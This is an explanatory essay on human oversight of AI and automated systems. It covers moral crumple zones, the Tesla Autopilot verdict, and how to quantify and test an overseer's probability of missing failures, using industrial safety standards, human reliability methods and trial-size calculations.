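In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that after an accident, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

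One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which used conventional automation. A relief valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators acted on misleading information, and much of the early blame fell on them. The Uber case also fits her argument, since the test operator was convicted and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company.

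Overseers who have no real choice may feel less responsible for the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. A plant operator given a button that managers expect nobody to press may likewise feel little responsibility for the outcome and still get the blame.

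### Three replies

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but point to cases where operators did catch automated errors and to designs that help. In one design, called conformal prediction, the AI gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate. The design concentrates human effort on cases where the AI is uncertain, but a confident error produces a set with a single wrong answer, which no person sees. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble those used to set up the method, so it can fail if the data drift.

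In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux accepts that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Drawing on democracies, which do not rely on their officials being good people, he proposes six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

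The tank's owner could apply several of these measures. An overseer's appointment could expire after a year unless the person passes a new test. Disabling the automatic monitor could require two people's agreement, and the production manager could be excluded from setting the rules for stopping. These measures would deal well with the €500 penalty, because an independent person would have to justify it and could remove it. They would help much less with the limits of human attention, because two people watching the same uneventful screen can both miss the same error. Waiting for a collective decision also takes time that an emergency may not allow.

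Green would require a public body to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public and its representatives would then review the case before the body could adopt the system. His objection to human oversight is therefore limited to oversight that nobody has tested.

This is the most convincing of the three replies for functional safety, because engineers already treat equipment this way. They would not rely on a level switch without grounds for estimating how often it fails, and the same should apply to an operator who replaces the switch. Evidence about rare failures is expensive because it takes many trials. But a deployer that cannot afford to find out whether its overseers succeed should not count on them, and should add automatic protection or keep the AI out of that job.

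None of these replies fully answers Elish, because good institutions still have accidents, and someone must then decide who was at fault. A Florida court recently divided the blame between a driver and a manufacturer.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

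Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this before the trial, writing that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She let the claim of inadequate warnings proceed, partly because drivers might struggle to find the risks in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

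The claimants' experts identified three design defects, which Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* summarises:

- Autopilot switched off if a driver kept their hands off the wheel for too long, but the driver could switch it on again at once by shifting into park and back into drive.
- Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways with limited access, but drivers could use it on any road with lane markings.
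- Autopilot neither warned McGee nor braked when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. This implies that the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million ($42.6 million / 0.33). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

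The division of fault fits the idea that responsibility can be shared. McGee had taken his eyes off the road and could have braked. Tesla decided where Autopilot would work and how strictly it would check the driver, which McGee could not change. But the result also depended on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. With the same split, a driver who sued Tesla would have received nothing in most American states, which bar claims by people who were mainly at fault. The driver would then have borne Tesla's share of the loss as well as their own, as in Elish's crumple zone.

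Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The best arguments for Tesla appear in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other trade groups. McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, so he was overriding the assistance system. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and the brief says no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could cause false braking and rear-end collisions.

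These arguments are stronger against the claim that the car should have braked than against the claim that Autopilot should have been limited to certain roads. A system that refused to switch on in Key Largo would not have had to take control back from a driver who was pressing the accelerator. The main question is whether McGee would then have left his phone on the floor, and the claimants' answer rests largely on his testimony that he trusted Autopilot. The argument from industry custom will also weaken. UN Regulation 171 now makes gaze monitoring a condition of approval in the countries that apply it, so a manufacturer will find it harder to call such monitoring unusual in a car built today.

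The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would reduce the total to about $170 million. In September, the claimants replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had a misleading impression of Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) described Tesla's latest request to overturn the verdict.

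Even if the verdict stands, it concerns a private driver and a manufacturer. When the overseer is an employee, there is also a third party, the deployer, who decides on training, shifts and penalties. In Europe, the Commission has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, but member states must adopt a revised Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. Bauer notes that courts may then presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Someone injured by a spill could use these rules against the company that made the tank-filling system. The rules cover products, not bonus schemes, so a claim against the plant's owner for fining operators who stopped the system would depend on national negligence and employment law.

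## How much safety a person can be credited with, and how to test it

Before equipment enters service, a safety engineer has to put a number on how likely its human overseer is to fail to prevent an accident when needed. This number is the overseer's probability of failure on demand. The higher it is, the more protection the equipment needs from other measures. Engineers can take the number from an industry convention, predict it or measure it in a test.

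### The usual limit of ten

In the process industries, an operator who responds to an alarm is usually credited with a risk reduction factor of no more than 10. HSE assumes that, in a well-designed system, operators fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten. It accepts that one in a hundred may be achievable, but only if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them. That would give a factor of 100, which is still short of the 200 that the tank needs.

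Failures of the equipment around the operator also count toward the limit. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm* definition applies the limit to the whole safety function, including the operator's action. Suppose the tank's level sensor and alarm fail on 2% of demands, the operator on 10% and the inlet valve on 2%. The function then works on 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 86% of demands, which is a risk reduction factor of about 7. For the function to reach a factor of 10, the operator could fail on only about 6% of demands.

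HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm with a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity safety function, which is one kind of highly managed alarm. Above 10, the alarm and the operator together count as a safety instrumented system, and HSE cites stricter conditions from EEMUA 191:

- Engineers design the alarm system to SIL 1 or 2 and normally keep it independent of the process control system.
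- The operator has a written response to each alarm that is "simple, obvious and invariant", and has trained in it.
- The alarm stands out from others, has the highest priority and stays in view while it is active.
- The company states what workload and performance it assumes, and verifies them.

The second condition is difficult to meet in AI oversight. "Stop the pump if the camera and the float gauge disagree" is an invariant response, but "decide whether the AI's plan is sensible" is not, because the right action depends on what the operator concludes. An operator who has to judge the AI's plans should therefore get less credit than the convention suggests, unless a test supports more.

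The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) points out that people can diagnose a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, which a simple automatic trip cannot do. But an operator who is free to dismiss false alarms might also dismiss a real one.

Plants commonly claim the factor of 10 for an operator's response to an alarm. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether they do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success. Inspections give reason for doubt. In a March 2026 EEMUA conference summary, human factors regulators report that they often find operators misunderstanding alarms or unsure what to do. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking the claim, which considers the time the operator needs and the conditions that affect performance. The tool can show whether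 a factor of 10 is justified, but it does not cover a factor of 100.

HSE also limits the failure rate that can be claimed for the supervised system. If a control system was not developed as safety-related, the claim can be no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Even if the software company says its AI would overfill the tank only once in a century, the owner still has to assume once in 11 years. An operator credited with a tenfold reduction would bring that to one spill in about 114 years, still far more frequent than the owner's limit of one in 1,000 years.

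### Controllability in road vehicles

ISO 26262 gives drivers credit through a rating called controllability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an estimate of the probability that a driver can mitigate a hazardous event by reacting in time. Engineers combine controllability with severity and exposure, which is how often the relevant driving situation arises, to assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. The percentages below come from an annex to the standard, and the last column applies to a potentially fatal hazard in a very common situation.

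| Class | Description | Share of people able to avoid harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage | None |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% | ASIL C |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | ASIL D |

An optimistic controllability rating can remove the ASIL requirement. Suppose cruise control fails to slow a car on a sharply curved motorway exit. The crash could be fatal (S3, the highest severity), but the situation is fairly uncommon (E2). The hazard gets ASIL B if it is rated difficult to control (C3), but no ASIL if it is rated easy to control (C1). In the test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle that their assistance system had not responded to. If that rate held on the road, such an event would belong in C3.

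The standard's advice on evidence is also generous. Its annex accepts 20 valid test runs without a failure as support for C2, although by its own calculation they demonstrate only 85% controllability. Demonstrating 90% takes 29 runs. For C1, according to the annex, a test may need too many people to be feasible. Manufacturers can use expert review instead, but Galaske, Farid and Bengler note in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that the industry's code of practice sets no quantifiable requirements for it.

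At higher levels of automation, the driver can generally no longer be credited with safety. From automation level 3, at which the car drives itself and may ask a person to take over, the controllability rating generally rises to C3, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). The person may be unable to control the vehicle at all.

Shinde and colleagues propose rating the vehicle's own fallback instead. They would base the rating on the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate, and reject any claim that omits the operating conditions, the definition of failure or the sample size. They would also check whether a particular scene allows the planned fallback, since a car designed to stop on the hard shoulder can't do so when the shoulder is blocked. These rules would also be sensible for claims about human overseers.

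### Predicting human error

Human reliability methods estimate a person's failure probability from a description of the task. The best known is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983). An analyst divides the task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and allows for errors that somebody would notice and correct. For diagnosis, THERP bases the failure probability on the time available. Its standard curve gives a control room crew a 0.1 probability of failing to diagnose a single abnormal event within 10 minutes, 0.01 within 20 and 0.001 within 30.

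SPAR-H is quicker to use. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) describe it in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, written for the NRC. The analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, then multiplies each by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty and work processes.

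Suppose the tank operator has to work out that the camera estimate is wrong, under high stress (×2) and in a moderately complex situation (×2). The probability of error then depends on how the analyst rates the display. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H keeps the probability below 1 by calculating it as 0.01M / (0.01(M − 1) + 1), where M is the product of all the multipliers.

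| Rating of the display | Multiplier | Probability of a failed diagnosis | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Poor | 10 | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

An analyst who considers only the screen's layout and legibility might choose the first row, while one who considers that the AI is showing a wrong level with high confidence would choose the last. The choice changes the credit by a factor of nearly 17, and SPAR-H's tables do not show which is right because the method was written for conventional nuclear plants.

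Tests moderately support these methods. In *The Validation of Three Human Reliability Quantification Techniques* (1997), Kirwan, Kennedy and colleagues had 30 assessors use THERP or one of two other methods on 30 tasks with known error rates. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% were within a factor of three. This is accurate enough to rank tasks by difficulty. But if a prediction of 0.01 is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true value could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.1, a range that covers two safety integrity levels.

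A later study, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014), compared predictions of crew performance with how crews performed in a nuclear simulator. In a straightforward scenario, 1 of 14 crews was too slow to identify and isolate a ruptured steam generator. When a second fault hid some of the usual signs, 7 of 14 were too slow. In another task, a valve leaked while its indicator showed it as closed, and none of the seven crews responded within the five minutes allowed. Different methods often gave predictions for the same task that differed by more than a factor of ten. A follow-up, *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (2016), found substantial differences even between predictions from teams that used the same method.

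The valve case is the closest of these to AI oversight, because a normal-looking display hid the failure from trained people. HSE warns that human reliability assessment requires experts and is subject to user error. For an AI system, the assessment is best used to find weak points in the design before a test, because a prediction alone is poor grounds for crediting a person with safety.

### When the person and the AI fail together

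Harm occurs only if the AI fails and the person misses that particular failure:

probability of harm = probability that the AI fails × probability that the person misses the failure, given that the AI has failed

Suppose an AI system fails dangerously once in 1,000 demands. An overseer who misses 10% of these failures reduces the rate of harm to 1 in 10,000. If the failures occur in cases that are hard for both the AI and the overseer, and the overseer misses half of them, the rate falls only to 1 in 2,000.

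The same overseer can have both miss rates. Suppose one situation in ten is hard, perhaps because of glare or an unusual layout. The overseer misses 5% of problems in easy situations and 55% in hard ones, so the average is (0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 55%) = 10%. But if nine in ten of the AI's failures occur in hard situations, the overseer misses (0.9 × 55%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 50% of them. An engineer who measured the overseer on a random mix of situations would expect a fifth of the harm that actually occurs.

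THERP has formulas for a related problem, in which failing at one task makes a person more likely to fail at the next. In these formulas, N is the probability of failing at the second task if the two are independent. The table applies the formulas to the AI in the example and an overseer with N = 0.1. The formulas were not derived for a person and an AI, so the results only illustrate how quickly dependence reduces the credit.

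| Dependence | Formula | Overseer's miss rate | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 1 in 6,900 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 23% | 1 in 4,400 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 1 in 1,800 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Dependence can come from the situation, from shared equipment or from the AI's influence on the person, as when radiologists missed more cancers because the software had not marked them. HSE tells designers to check whether protective systems share components, power supplies, surroundings, procedures or staff. For example, an overseer who sees the tank only through the AI's camera relies on the same critical component as the AI.

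A safety analysis should also not credit the same person twice. If two alarms alert the same operator, and each has a risk reduction factor of 10, their combined factor is not 100, because an operator who has left the room will miss both.

### Designing the test

Testers can measure the overseer's miss rate directly by planting failures and counting how many the overseer misses. For the tank, operators could run ordinary transfers in a simulator for a whole shift, with their normal paperwork and alarms from other units. At some point, the AI's level estimate would go wrong without warning.

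The participants should resemble the people who will do the job. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a study of silent failures in driving automation, recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who owned a car with such automation or said they knew its features. That group is reasonable for comparing interfaces, but its results can't show how a 70-year-old with a new car would respond. At the tank, the participants should include night-shift staff and recent recruits, and exclude the engineers who designed the display.

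The choice of failures matters as much, because obvious errors would measure the 10% in the example above and not the 50%. Testers should take them from errors the AI has actually made, including confident ones on ordinary-looking inputs. Gaube and colleagues say that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. A test should therefore continue until the simulated pump has stopped and the valve has shut, and record three results:

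- The hit rate, which is the share of planted failures that the overseer corrects before harm would occur. A correct action that comes too late counts as a miss.
- False interventions, which are stops when nothing was wrong. Somebody who stops every transfer has a perfect hit rate.
- The response time of every participant, including the slowest.

### How many trials are enough

If an overseer's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10%, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%. After such a run, testers can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%.

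| Miss rate to rule out | Catches needed with no misses | Trials needed if one failure is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% (the tank's target) | 598 | 947 |

The testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand. If they keep adding trials after each miss until the figures look good, the 95% confidence no longer holds. They should also plan for the possibility that good overseers fail the test by chance. Overseers whose true miss rate is 5% meet a 10% limit, but they will catch all 29 failures only 23% of the time (0.95²⁹).

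The table assumes independent trials, so 30 failures shown to three operators are not equivalent to one failure shown to each of 30. If one operator in five is much worse than the rest, three chosen at random will include none of the weak ones about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), however many failures each sees. People also become more alert after the first failure. The cleanest design therefore shows each person one unexpected failure, which means 29 trials need 29 people and 299 need 299. If each of 48 participants caught the one failure they were shown, the result would support a miss rate below about 6%.

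A plant with six operators cannot run even the smallest of these tests by itself. The provider could run them by recruiting operators from many customers, and each plant could then check that its own staff and workload match the test conditions. Few providers will find 598 operators for the tank test, so test evidence alone is unlikely ever to justify giving a person the same credit as the level switch.

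### Medicine and nuclear control rooms

Two industries already require tests with users, though mainly to find design faults. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA asks manufacturers to have representative users perform the critical tasks on the final design under realistic conditions. It recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group and expects manufacturers to investigate why each serious error happened.

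The FDA supports its figure of 15 test users with research in which groups of that size found an average of 97% of a product's usability problems. But 15 users are too few to measure a miss rate. If all 15 succeed, the result supports only a failure rate below 18%, or a risk reduction factor of about 5.5. A manufacturer can cite such a test as evidence that the alarm is understandable, but not that nurses will respond to 99% of alarms.

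For nuclear control rooms, the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) describes how to validate the complete system. Crews operate a full simulator through normal work, equipment failures and accidents, with both the usual and the minimum number of staff. The plant sets the criteria for success in advance, and people from the design organisation cannot serve as operators. The number of crews is usually small, which limits the statistical strength of the results. The method is useful for AI oversight because it tests people, displays, procedures and staffing together, and a failure in any of them can spoil the result.

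### Tests for automation bias

To measure automation bias, testers can give overseers the same cases with and without the AI's output, as in the knee MRI experiment, and count the wrong answers that overseers give only when they see an incorrect output. The cases should test for both commission and omission errors, because a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

AESIA suggests that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. In its insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The deployer uses the mode before the system enters service and for training. AESIA sets no pass mark, so a deployer should choose one in advance based on the risk assessment.

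The draft European standard may not give much more detail. According to DIN's contents list, the clause on testing for automation bias is less than a page long. That leaves little room for a full test method, so providers will probably have to justify their own.

### Planted failures in service

A test before sale can't show whether overseers remain alert two years later. Airport security checks screeners' alertness on the job with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report it see a message that it was artificial, and those who clear the bag see a message that they missed it.

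*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends that airports combine data over time before judging individuals, use a large and representative library of threats, and allow for how difficult each image is. Otherwise a screener may score badly only because the machine showed knives edge-on in crowded bags. Meuter and Lacherez used projected threats at an Australian airport in *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016) and found that detection declined over longer sessions when bags arrived quickly. Airports could use that finding to set shift lengths.

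Planting threats also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Planting makes threats less rare, so it probably improves detection of real ones too. If so, the measured rate applies only while planting continues, and the company loses its basis for the credit if it stops.

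A deployer should occasionally test the whole checkpoint as well as the person at the screen, because good scores on projected images do not prove that the whole checkpoint works. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered body scanners and hand searches, so they are weak evidence about X-ray screening alone.

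AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a working system could cause real harm. This objection is decisive for an insulin pump that might deliver the wrong dose. It is weaker where the planted error cannot reach the equipment, as in airport screening, where a fake bomb is added to the on-screen image of a real bag. At the tank, the company could show a false level on the operator's display while the float gauge, the level switch and the automatic monitor kept working from the true level. It would have to reveal the test as soon as the operator responded, stop planting errors during any real disturbance, and tell staff to treat every anomaly as genuine.

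If each operator faced one a week, the 5.5 operators who staff the tank around the clock would take about 54 weeks to face 299 planted errors. Because these would be repeated trials on a few people, they would support a claim only about those people.

### Why override logs do not measure detection

Many companies already record how often overseers reject or change an AI system's output. These counts combine correct and incorrect interventions and omit every failure that nobody noticed, so they are weaker evidence of oversight than they look. In this invented example, two systems each produce 10,000 outputs and have 40 overrides.

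| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in the log | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, real failures caught | 38 | 30 |
| Of these, false interventions | 2 | 10 |
| Real failures in total | 50 | 400 |
| Share of failures caught | 76% | 7.5% |

Only the first row appears in the log. A change in overrides over time is equally ambiguous, because they fall both when the AI improves and when overseers stop checking.

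To estimate detection from normal operation, somebody has to check outputs that the overseer accepted. Suppose an independent expert re-examines 500 of System A's 9,960 accepted outputs, chosen at random, and finds 5 dangerous errors. That suggests about 100 missed failures, so the overseer caught roughly 38 of 138, or 28%. With only 5 errors in the sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 14% to 54%. The table gives System A only 12 missed failures, which shows how far one sample can mislead. A larger sample would narrow the range. The expert must judge the outputs without seeing what the overseer decided.
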